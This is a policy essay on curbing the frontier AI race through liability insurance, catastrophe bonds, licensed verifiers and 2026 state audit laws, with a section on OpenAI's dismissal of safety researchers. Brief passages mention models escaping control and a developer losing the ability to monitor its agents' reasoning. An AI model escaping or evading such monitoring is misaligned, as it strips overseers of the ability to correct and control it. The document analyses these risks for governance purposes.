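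American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurers, has a monopoly on the liability insurance that US nuclear plants must carry. There have been too few nuclear accidents to set premiums from past claims, so nuclear insurers have to model how an accident might happen. ANI employs nuclear engineers who inspect the plants regularly, and it adjusts each plant's premium based on an engineering score.

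Nuclear plant operators began to police one another after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades plants, and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Operators must join INPO to buy the insurer's cover, and INPO's inspections affect their premiums. After one company ignored warnings, INPO took them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

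It is hard to say how much insurance contributed to this safety record. ANI already insured the operators against liability at the time of the Three Mile Island accident. Since 1975, every operator had also been required to help pay for a major accident at any other operator's plant, but only after it happened. Trout observes that this obligation did not lead them to form an effective body to police themselves. They formed one only after Three Mile Island, when they also began paying premiums to their mutual in advance. A federal regulator that could revoke licences backed the whole arrangement.

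The nuclear precedent is even weaker evidence about pace. Nuclear construction in the United States slowed after 1979, but Trout attributes this to a public and regulatory backlash. Most American electricity companies at the time also had regional monopolies, so an operator that shut a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to a faster rival, whereas a frontier developer that stops work might.

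The sums were also small compared with the $1 trillion example. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), countries in the Paris Convention on nuclear liability combine at least €700 million of private insurance with €500 million from the national government and €300 million jointly from the member states. That totals €1.5 billion, more than half of it from governments.

### A nuclear-style regime for AI

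Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed a similar regime for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. The developer of a frontier model would be strictly liable for harm to third parties and have to insure against it. The developer alone would be liable, so that insurers could commit more money to a single policy. The regime would also cap liability, because Trout expected premiums to be prohibitive without a cap.

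Trout also argued that insurance would correct a bias in who wins the race. The highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimates the prize's value. Similarly, the developer that moves fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. A compulsory premium makes that developer pay according to an insurer's estimate of the danger, and the insurer loses money if its estimate is too low.

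The level of the cap affects safety effort and pace differently. Trout suggested that raising the cap far above $200 billion would add little care and would simply reduce how much risky work developers do. He saw this as a reason for a cap, but a government that wants to slow the race should see it as a reason against one. With a fully insured cap of $200 billion, the developer in the example is still $3 billion better off if it rushes.

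By December 2025, Trout no longer thought the industry's main problem was that companies couldn't pay large damages. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay a $20 billion claim, although some start-ups could not. He also doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against an accident, but this is only a guess about two people. He tested companies' ability to pay only against a $20 billion claim, the limit of private cover. A $1 trillion claim would exceed the net assets of each of the four large companies, which were in the hundreds of billions.

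In his framework of that year, he asks what makes uninsured companies careless, and then whether insurers could correct it without creating too much moral hazard. The table lists the conditions under which he expects insurance to reduce risk.

| Condition | Why it helps |
|---|---|
| The accidents are rare, very large and harm outsiders | Customers have little reason to demand precautions, and insurers cannot wait for claims to teach them the risk |
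| There are a few large policies | An inspection costs little compared with the sum at stake |
| The insurer is a specialist or a mutual | It employs people who know the industry, or its customers' own money is at risk |
| Insurers face little competition | Rivals cannot copy their safety research or win customers with laxer terms |
| Liability is clear and strict | Preventing harm pays better than arguing about blame |

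Studies of pollution insurance give some support to the first condition. Insurance against small, frequent pollution appears to have sometimes made firms more careless, while insurance against catastrophes such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced harm.

Trout concludes that insurance could greatly reduce catastrophic risk from frontier AI, but only if the government intervenes. He warns against requiring many companies to buy modest cover for a wide range of harms, because insurers would do little to assess the risk and would wait for claims to come in. He would instead require only the few leading developers to insure, for at least about $2 billion each, against named catastrophes that insurers normally exclude. He would also bar developers from using "captives", insurance companies that they own, because a captive would do little to restrain its parent.

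He does not expect premiums alone to ease the race. If fair premiums were an insurer's only tool, a developer would face the same choice between safety and speed as before. But an insurer also sets conditions, and because it has no stake in which customer wins, it can hold them all to a minimum safety standard. This would increase safety effort, with no particular effect on pace.

Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6–10% of the sum insured for cover of a few hundred million dollars, and he doubts that many would offer much more than $500 million. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion or more on research in 2024, and budgets have grown since. If rushing added one percentage point to the yearly risk of a full payout, a fair premium on that policy would rise by $20 million, which is very little compared with a lead worth $5 billion.

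The insurer also has a limited stake. Preventing the extra risk would save it $20 million a year, while society would save $10 billion, or 500 times as much. An insurer that looked only at its own payouts would spend far too little on inspections. Trout responds that measures against insurable disasters should also help prevent larger ones. That is plausible for fixing a leaky test environment, since the leak could cause either kind of disaster, but less plausible for long-term research on controlling models more capable than today's.

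### The warning from cyber insurance

In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to help the market for cyber insurance grow. The department hoped that insurers would find out which precautions worked and reward customers for adopting them. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) describe how the market grew but did little to improve security.

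Cyber insurers had little data because companies did not have to report most incidents. Attackers also changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones, and a surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers. Inspecting a large company's network properly requires expensive specialists, so most insurers relied on questionnaires instead. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) even if some old accounts lacked it. Insurers generally based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a customer that improved its security could expect to pay the same.

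Insurance could make a frontier developer more reckless if the premium depends only on revenue. Suppose rushing adds one percentage point to the risk of a $20 billion accident, which the developer could afford to pay for. Without insurance, rushing has an expected cost to the developer of $200 million. Full cover at that kind of premium would remove this cost.

A liability insurer can also reduce its payouts without reducing harm by helping its customers win in court. Schwarcz and Wolff suggest that cyber insurers may avoid collecting details of an incident in case the victims' lawyers obtain them. A similar practice in AI would deprive regulators and other developers of the evidence they need to prevent the next accident.

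Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be at least as hard to insure as cyber risk. There is little data on the harm AI has done, and experts don't agree on how to secure it. Many businesses also depend on the same few models, so one fault could affect a large share of an insurer's customers at once. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests now. In cybersecurity, a federal law on reporting incidents came two decades after California's first law on reporting data breaches, in 2002. LawAI, a legal research institute, published a similar argument in connection with California's SB 53, which emphasises transparency over liability.

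The replies come mostly from people with a stake in the business. LawAI also published a response to Schwarcz and Wolff by an author who works for AIUC and who says third-party checks could turn into box-ticking. Trout's main reply is that an insurer can demand a precaution without pricing it. Cyber insurers now often refuse to cover companies without multi-factor authentication, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' nervousness in the 2010s with helping to make it standard. Trout accepts that assessing the risk of each developer's technology would be very difficult, but points out that a government agency would have the same difficulty.

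He also argues that crude premiums are better than none, since a company would at least pay more as it grew or sold to riskier industries. This may be true of the risk from sales, but the argument does not apply to the race. A premium based on revenue makes it more expensive to serve customers but does not change the cost of using an unreleased model in research. A developer might even move chips from serving customers to research. To slow the race, the premium would have to rise with something more closely tied to the pace of development, such as the compute a developer spends on capability research.

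Both sides agree that crude pricing can keep insurers solvent. In 2017, cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of the premiums they earned, even though the NotPetya cyberattack caused $3 billion in insured losses that year. Insurers' profits are therefore not evidence that their customers are secure.

The best reason to expect more from AI insurance is that there are so few frontier developers. An insurer with half a dozen customers and billions of dollars at stake on each could afford to station engineers at every one. The AI analysis in METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack cost 0.2% of the $200 million that one policy might bring in each year. Finding enough qualified engineers would be harder than paying them. They would also have to keep up with models that developers replace every few months, whereas a nuclear engineer can inspect the same reactor for decades.

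### What insurers offered in 2026

Insurers were growing more reluctant to cover AI at all, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. It cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, in which generative AI failed three of nine standard tests of insurability and raised difficulties on five more. CSIS considers a lack of information the most fundamental problem. Insurers cannot see which models their customers use and for what, or whether the safeguards those customers claim exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and insurers in it never developed a way to verify such claims.

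Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mapped the market in more detail in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, comparing 55 threats from AI with 14 insurance products that cover AI, six older types of policy and six exclusions. For each pair, three people judged whether insurers covered the threat, excluded it, left the matter unclear or took no public position. They worked mainly from public material because the contracts are rarely available. Their count of covered threats is therefore an upper bound, and a court might read the contracts differently.

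Insurers are covering some types of AI risk and excluding others. Since 2018, Munich Re has covered losses from models whose performance declines. Armilla, which operates through the Lloyd's market, covers false outputs and some wider liabilities. Other products cover copyright disputes or fraud that uses faked video. But Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has introduced exclusions for generative AI. If an older policy does not mention AI, payment may depend on how a court classifies the loss.

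Leung and colleagues regard only one threat as a new problem for insurance, the dependence of many businesses on a few models. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers might absorb a very large loss at one company but could not easily price a mistake by an AI provider that caused losses at many companies at once.

Developers' ordinary policies do little to fill this gap. Trout is almost certain that they exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and critical infrastructure failures, and that they cap each claim at far less than the total cover. A frontier developer that rushes therefore currently pays almost nothing extra for the catastrophic risk it adds.

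### Mutuals, bonds and government backstops

Trout proposes that the government give developers a choice between two kinds of insurer. The developers could form a mutual, which would return any surplus to its members and could borrow engineers from them. If they failed to agree, the government would force insurers to form a joint underwriting association, in which several insurers share a risk that none wants to take alone. Trout expects the association to charge more than a mutual and to do less to prevent accidents.

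A mutual might also limit pace, because its members would share the losses if one of them rushed. Suppose three developers split losses of up to $20 billion equally, and one of them rushes, raising the risk of a $20 billion loss by one percentage point. The group's expected losses rise by $200 million, and the other two developers pay about $133 million of that. Those two could vote to make cover conditional on a waiting period before internal use. Since the law would require cover, this condition would work as a common rule. Trout thinks a well-designed mandate could also protect such cooperation on safety from antitrust law, although a waiting period might look more like a restraint on competition than an ordinary safety practice.

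But the members would vote in their own interests. Members who were behind could use the rules to hold back a leader whose models were safe. If all the members preferred to race, as both firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's model when the danger is low, they could keep the conditions loose and leave the public to bear the rest of the risk.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for losses too extreme for traditional insurance. Investors put up money at the start and earn a high rate of interest. If a specified disaster happens before the bond matures, some or all of their money goes towards the losses. Because the money is set aside in advance, it would still be available if the developer went bankrupt. Alphabet used such bonds in 2020 to insure itself against earthquakes.

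The bonds are also meant to push developers towards tougher safety standards. If investors thought a developer's haste had added a percentage point to the yearly risk, they would want another $100 million a year in interest on a $10 billion bond. But they would need good information to notice the added risk, and most investors know less about AI than a specialist insurer would. A bond also needs a trigger that nobody can dispute. Seismologists can measure an earthquake, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disagreement over what counts as an AI incident.

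Only a government could pay for the largest losses. Developers may already expect it to rescue them or their victims, which weakens their incentive to be careful. Economists call this charity hazard. A formal backstop would let the government charge for the protection, but a flat charge would give developers no reason to slow down. Trout reports that the American national flood insurance programme has struggled to set prices that reflect risk, and that the American terrorism programme and the Price-Anderson indemnity charged essentially flat rates.

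A government could in principle tax developers for the whole risk, including losses that nobody would survive to claim. In the example, the tax would cost the rushing developer $10 billion and make waiting the better choice. But if officials estimated the added risk at 0.4 percentage points instead of one, the tax would be only $4 billion and the developer would rush. Officials could not detect this error from past claims.

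### How insurance compares with public rules

The table sets compulsory insurance beside two of the public rules that AI Futures Project proposed.

| | Compulsory insurance | Minimum shares of compute | Ceiling on assessed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| How quickly it adjusts | At each renewal, usually yearly | When a regulator or legislature changes the shares | With each new assessment |
| What someone must know | The chance and cost of an accident, and how the developer's conduct affects them | How the developer uses its chips | The chance of a catastrophe |
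| What it mainly changes | Safety effort | Pace | Both |

Insurers can revise their terms every year, while a legislature may take several years to pass a law. But a yearly policy would have to let the insurer reassess the risk whenever a new model appeared. Insurers may also respond to a shock by leaving the market, as many did with terrorism cover after the September 2001 attacks. If the law required cover that nobody would sell, every developer would have to stop. A government should decide beforehand whether it wants such a halt or would insure developers itself.

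Insuring against a catastrophe requires at least as much information as enforcing a risk ceiling, because an insurer has to estimate the catastrophe's cost as well as its likelihood. An auditor enforcing minimum compute shares needs neither estimate. But an insurer, unlike a government assessor, has a financial reason to get its estimates right for losses it would have to pay.

Insurance and a common limit on pace differ most in how they affect speed: a premium lets the developer decide whether speed is worth the money, while a common limit applies however much the developer values winning. If the lead in the example were worth $20 billion instead of $5 billion, even charging the developer for all the added harm would not deter it. Trout points out that the leaders of these companies talk about the race as though it will decide humanity's future, and people who believe that may pay almost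 any premium. Similarly, in Gan's model, charging developers for the hazard they add to one another removes only part of the race's danger.

Trout does not present insurance as a substitute for regulation, and he acknowledges that effective private oversight could discourage the government from building its own expertise. Still, insurance and regulation could support each other. The government could limit the pace of development by law and also require insurance, with premiums helping to pay for inspections by the insurers' own engineers or by licensed private verifiers. A developer that secretly exceeded the limit would expose its insurer to more risk than the premium covered, so the insurer would have its own reason to look for violations.

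## Who should do the checking, and who should pay?

Instead of relying on an insurer's engineers, a government could send its own staff, license private firms to do the work, or let each developer choose an assessor. All of these inspectors could examine the same things, but their incentives depend on who hires, pays and can dismiss them, and on who sees their findings.

| | Who selects | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Who reads the findings |
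|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | The government | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | The government | Officials, and the public if they publish |
| Licensed private verifier | Usually the developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The developer, by changing firms, or the government, by withdrawing the licence | The developer and the licensing body |
| Assessor chosen by the developer | The developer | The developer or charitable donors | The developer, by ending access | The developer, and others if the contract allows |
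| Testing body funded by insurers | Insurers | Insurers, who recover the cost through premiums | Insurers | Insurers, and the public if the body publishes ratings |

A government agency does not need developers' money, but it depends on politicians. The Trump administration reportedly pushed out one CAISI director after four days.

An assessor that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. According to CNBC (2026), METR accepted no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack. METR is funded by donations, and in August it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. But OpenAI decided whether to give METR access, and could refuse next time. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor needs to know whether it will lose its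 business after an unfavourable report.

Anthropic directly pays one of its assessors, Faculty, an AI firm owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic said it did this because the work was urgent, and that in the long run funding should come from pooled or government sources.

### The case for private verifiers

An independent verification organisation is a private body that a government licenses to assess AI developers or models. Gillian Hadfield, one of the idea's main proponents, describes "regulatory markets" in which the government sets the level of safety it wants and licensed bodies compete to check whether developers reach it. Fathom, a nonprofit, turned a related proposal into model legislation. It also helped draft the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 that would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers.

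Supporters argue that private verifiers would understand the technology better than officials and could update their tests without waiting for a new law. Private verifiers could also pay more than the American government, which limits most civil servants to about $200,000 a year, far less than frontier developers pay experienced researchers. A verifier that worked for several developers could use what it learned at one to inspect the others, within the limits of confidentiality.

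Private firms can also grow quickly. Vals AI, a start-up that measures how well models do industry-specific work, went from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. But its tests mostly measure usefulness, and far fewer people can judge catastrophic risk. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

### Competition for customers

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) compares licensed verifiers with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, so an agency that was too strict risked losing the work. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, likewise told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could start "rubber-stamping" to keep developers' business.

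The race between developers can lead verifiers to compete on speed. Suppose six developers each need one assessment a year, and two verifiers each charge $10 million per assessment. A thorough assessment takes eight weeks and costs the verifier $6 million, while a quick one takes two weeks and costs $2 million. If both verifiers are thorough, each gets three customers and makes a profit of $12 million. If one switches to quick assessments and all six developers are in a hurry, they all go to it, and it makes $48 million while its rival makes nothing. If both are quick, each makes $24 million.

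A verifier therefore earns more by working quickly, whatever the other verifier does, just as a developer in the prisoner's dilemma does better by rushing. Two developers that both rush end up worse off than if both had waited. But two quick verifiers earn twice as much as two thorough ones, and the public bears the loss, so the verifiers have no reason to ask for a common rule.

A thorough verifier couldn't win its customers back by cutting its price. If each week of delay costs a developer $50 million, six extra weeks cost $300 million, so the developer would choose the quick verifier even if the thorough one charged nothing. This applies when a developer must pass an assessment before it can train or release a model. If an annual audit doesn't delay training or release, speed matters much less, but a developer would still prefer a lenient auditor.

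### Boeing's own inspectors

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when a regulator relies on the firm it regulates. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers of its own, so it left much of the checking to employees whom Boeing chose, paid and managed. Boeing was also in a hurry, because Airbus was already selling a more fuel-efficient version of its competing jet.

The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down if a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In both crashes, the sensor gave false readings and the software repeatedly forced the nose down. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. The agency depended on Boeing for information as well as inspectors, so it did not know it had a reason to use its power to refuse a certificate.

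American airlines had gone years with very few fatal accidents under the same system, so delegation does not always fail. It is most dangerous when the manufacturer is under pressure and the design contains something new, both of which are normal in frontier AI. Developers also employ many of the people who understand their models best, so an AI regulator would be tempted to delegate as the FAA did.

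Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the employees whom large manufacturers choose for this work. That gives the agency a say in who is selected, but the manufacturer still pays those employees. Licensing private AI verifiers would have a similar effect if developers could still choose among them.

### Do the remedies work?

A regulator could instead assign a verifier to each developer, as Anthropic suggested in June. In the example, each verifier would then have three customers however it worked. A verifier could no longer win its rival's customers by pleasing developers with quick work, but it would still make a profit of $24 million instead of $12 million by working quickly, because quick work costs less.

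To remove that as well, the regulator could repeat some of the assessments and withdraw the licence of any verifier whose work was poor. Suppose losing the licence costs a verifier $60 million, or five years of profits from thorough work. If developers choose their verifiers, the first verifier to switch to quick work gains $36 million in a year, so deterring it would require a chance of being caught above 60%. If verifiers are assigned instead, it gains only $12 million, and a chance above 20% is enough. If the regulator repeated one of the six assessments each year, chosen at random, each verifier would have a 50% chance of being checked. That would be enough if the check detected poor work more than 40% of the time.

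This partly answers one of Weil's objections to licensed verifiers. He argues that a public body would turn to verifiers because it lacks expertise, but would need that same expertise to police them. The regulator in the example needs only enough experts to repeat one assessment in six. Those experts would still have to be skilled enough to overrule a verifier and independent enough to withstand pressure from the developer.

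With pooled fees, each developer pays into a fund, and the regulator pays the verifiers from it. This changes little if developers can still choose their verifiers, because the fund pays whichever verifier they prefer and the quick one still gets all six customers. Pooling helps when the regulator also assigns the verifiers, because no developer can then threaten to withhold payment. The developers could still lobby together for a smaller fund.

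These ideas have been tested in practice on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and arranged for other engineers to repeat some of the auditors' measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they inspected polluted less.

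That is encouraging evidence for combining the remedies, although the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Pollution is also easier to check, because a second engineer can measure the same chimney. Inspectors could similarly repeat a test of whether a developer's monitors cover all its AI agents, but they have no comparable way to check an estimate of the chance that next year's model will escape control.

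Another remedy is to make verifiers liable for harm that their careless work allows. Suppose a quick assessment leaves the risk of a $20 billion accident one percentage point higher than a thorough one would. The expected harm rises by $200 million. But a verifier with $71 million, the amount METR recently raised, can lose only that much, so its own expected loss rises by about $0.7 million, less than the $4 million it saves by working quickly. Liability would therefore deter it only if the law also required it to carry much more insurance, and its insurer would then have to judge whether its work was thorough. A small nonprofit might decide that the work was no longer worth the risk.

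### Product tests and crash tests

Supporters of private verifiers often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Manufacturers pay UL to test their goods, which looks like the same conflict of interest. Weil argues that this arrangement works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could hurt. A shopper who fears an electrical fire prefers a kettle with a trustworthy mark, so a manufacturer gains from a strict test. A company that buys an AI service has much less reason to insist on strict testing if the main danger is that the model attacks somebody else.

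UL also started under different conditions. Fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau because they had to pay when faulty wiring burned buildings down. Weil says the laboratory earned its authority in the decades when it answered to insurers.

He therefore prefers the model of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund. Among other things, the institute rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. A pedestrian has no say in which car a driver buys, but the driver's insurer may have to pay for the pedestrian's injuries, so it wants accurate ratings. In Weil's plan, frontier developers would have to carry liability insurance, and each insurer would use its own specialists or an independent firm to assess its customer. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay.

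The insurer would reassess the developer whenever there was a new frontier training run, a release of model weights or an unexpected ability. Weil accepts that some developers might have to slow down because they could not afford the premium for what they wanted to do. The plan could therefore affect the pace of development as well as safety effort, though the previous section's doubts about insurance pricing apply here too.

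The comparison with cars has limits. The institute can buy a car from a dealer, but a testing body for frontier AI would need a right to examine models that nobody outside the developer can use. Insurers can also compare crash ratings with a huge number of ordinary accidents, and they will never have such a record for AI catastrophes.

Weil concedes that premiums are unlikely to reflect the most extreme risks. He cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. An insurer with a $2 billion policy would bear 1/8,000 of a loss that large, so it would have little more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, with liability for false ones, and would keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. But that oversight needs government experts, whom he thinks the insurance model could do without.

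A government could divide the checking between insurers and verifiers assigned by a regulator. Insurers have good reason to check for harms they would have to pay for, such as a customer's data leaking or an agent breaking into another company. For catastrophes that no insurance policy would cover, verifiers that the regulator assigns and pays from a levy would have better incentives than ones the developer hires. In both cases, the government would need some technical staff of its own.

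### What three state laws require

Illinois and California passed laws on AI auditing in 2026, and none of them adopts this design. The table summarises their texts.

| Law | What it requires | What it leaves voluntary or unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | An annual independent audit of each large frontier developer from 2028 | Which auditor the developer hires, and when it changes auditor |
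| California SB 813 | State criteria for independent verification organisations by 2028 | Whether any developer uses one |
| California AB 1405 | Registration of anyone who sells audits of compliance with state AI rules from 2029 | Whether the state or the public sees the audit report |

Illinois goes furthest. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit in the state's law as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. The law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. The state senate voted for the bill 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

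Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer hires and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier safety. It gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, but the developer can require it to work on site and restrict note-taking. The text does not stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor the following year.

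The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's safety rules, which include following its own published safety framework. The developer chooses the risk thresholds in that framework, so a company with lax thresholds could pass. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. State officials can ask for access, but their access is also subject to redactions for trade secrets and security, so only the developer and the auditor are sure to see the whole report.

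A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. If a week's head start is worth $50 million, as in the earlier example, the first penalty equals less than four hours of that lead. The law already charges large developers a form of pooled fee to cover the state's costs of administering it, and a future amendment could make them share the cost of the audits in the same way.

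The text of the bill in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows California to designate verifiers but expressly does not require any developer to hire one. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for designation and the grounds for ending it. A designated verifier can charge the developer it assesses market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The verifier must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding.

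A developer might hire a verifier anyway to help it in a lawsuit. The law makes an audit under a recognised standard relevant to a case but not conclusive. Under an early version, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a model certified by a verifier had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. Weil criticised that kind of protection because it rewards developers for getting a certificate, whether or not they have reduced the risk. He wrote in July that SB 813 had failed, but Governor Gavin Newsom signed the version without the presumption on 9 September.

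Newsom signed AB 1405 the same day. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone selling audits of AI systems' compliance with California law must register with the state from 2029. Auditors may not assess their own earlier work, and anyone can report them for misconduct. The state can remove an auditor from the registry, but only after giving them a chance to fix the problem. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead of some of these requirements.

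The auditor must give its report to the company it audits, and the law does not require anyone to send a copy to the state. Individual auditors may not seek a job with that company during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards, but the final law does not include that rule. Auditors can therefore apply as soon as the audit ends, which gives those who hope for a job at the company a reason to be lenient.

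OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the California bills. SB 813 doesn't require either company to do anything, so their endorsement is weak evidence about whether they would accept a strict verifier. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the laws were only a first step and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

None of the three laws requires a developer to wait for an assessment before training or releasing a model. They might increase safety effort, but they do not limit the pace of development. A developer would also not learn from an Illinois audit whether its rivals were slowing down, because the law does not require the auditor to measure how fast they are developing models.

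### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors need a developer's staff to talk to them, however a government arranges for assessors to be chosen and paid. A dispute in early October 2026 showed how fragile that cooperation can be. It concerned OpenAI's dismissal of Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had worked on safety and alignment. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

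OpenAI told CNBC that it had fired them for violating its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". In a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces, it said an internal investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described in public. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said it had never fired anyone for doing so.

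The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang warned that remaining staff would conclude they could lose their jobs for working closely with outsiders.

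Both accounts suggest that contact with outside evaluators played some part in the firings. People familiar with the matter told *The Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI accused the three researchers of giving confidential information to a safety organisation, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI said the misconduct went further. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers broke clear rules and whether that was the real reason they were fired. OpenAI has not published the details that would let an outsider decide, and the researchers have an obvious interest in their own version.

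KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports Balesni's fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to break with METR. OpenAI did not do so, and METR was one of the four assessors it announced agreements with in November. The dismissals may have a more lasting effect on staff. Even if OpenAI was right to fire all three, an employee who doesn't know which rule the three broke has a reason to tell an assessor less.

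Current laws leave a gap in protection for developers' staff who speak to outside auditors. Illinois protects safety staff who report a serious danger to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not to an outside auditor. AB 1405 protects whistleblowers who work for the auditor, but not those who work for the developer. A legislature could extend protection to staff who report to official assessors. It could also require developers to state in writing what staff may share with assessors, and to give written reasons if they dismiss someone for sharing too much. The assessor's duty of confidentiality would still protect trade secrets.

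## Would national rules hand the lead to a foreign rival?

The laws and inspections described so far bind developers in particular countries. A US limit on capability research would apply to OpenAI and Anthropic but not to DeepSeek or any other Chinese developer. Opponents argue that such a limit would put the whole country in the position of the developer that waits while its rival rushes. In the first table, that developer gets 2 instead of the 5 it would get by rushing too.

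Falling behind may also harm a country more than a company. A developer that falls behind loses customers, but a government has to fear that a rival with much better AI could break into its networks, overtake its weapons research and dictate terms to it. Its courts also can't fine a foreign power for rushing. If the foreign developer is also less careful, the world will face the same dangerous technology a few months later, and the country that slowed down will have given up its lead for nothing. Amodei himself once made a similar argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes his 2023 testimony to the US Senate that pausing American development would only hand power "to adversaries who do not share our values".

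Chinese leaders also describe AI as a contest between great powers. In 2023 China's regulators dropped a plan to license every generative AI service in advance. Scholars suggest they did so partly to help domestic companies compete. Each government can therefore justify its haste by pointing to the other's.

### What deregulation would have to achieve

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that giving up safety rules would bring the promised security only if three claims were all true: a burst of speed creates a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than careless development takes away.

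Abiri disputes the first claim by pointing to how quickly Chinese models caught up. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China at the time. Open publication helped followers, since developers released about two thirds of new foundation models openly in 2023.

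Those measurements are now almost two years old, and both models score too close to the maximum on the test for it to show how far apart they are. In June 2026, Anthropic estimated that many other companies would match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, which suggests a larger gap for the most capable closed models. A lead of a few months can also mean a large gap in capability if AI speeds up its own development. In Gan's full-speed scenario, a follower exactly six months behind would have made less than a third of the takeoff period's capability gains by the time the leader had made all of them.

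On the second claim, Abiri finds that well-designed rules can speed up an industry. The US drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress gave it more money and fixed deadlines. Chinese developers also face rules, and a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot ERNIE by about six months. These examples support rules that make developers more careful, but not a limit on pace, which works only by slowing developers down.

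Abiri rejects the third claim, arguing that a rival soon acquires whatever the leader develops, including tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons. In that case both countries end up less safe, which is what the title means by "mutually assured deregulation." But a country that slows down alone could also end up less safe, depending on how quickly its rival advances.

### How long would China need to catch up?

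In August 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that the United States was 4 to 8 months ahead of China in capability, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. The second figure is larger because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, so China would have less to copy if American development slowed.

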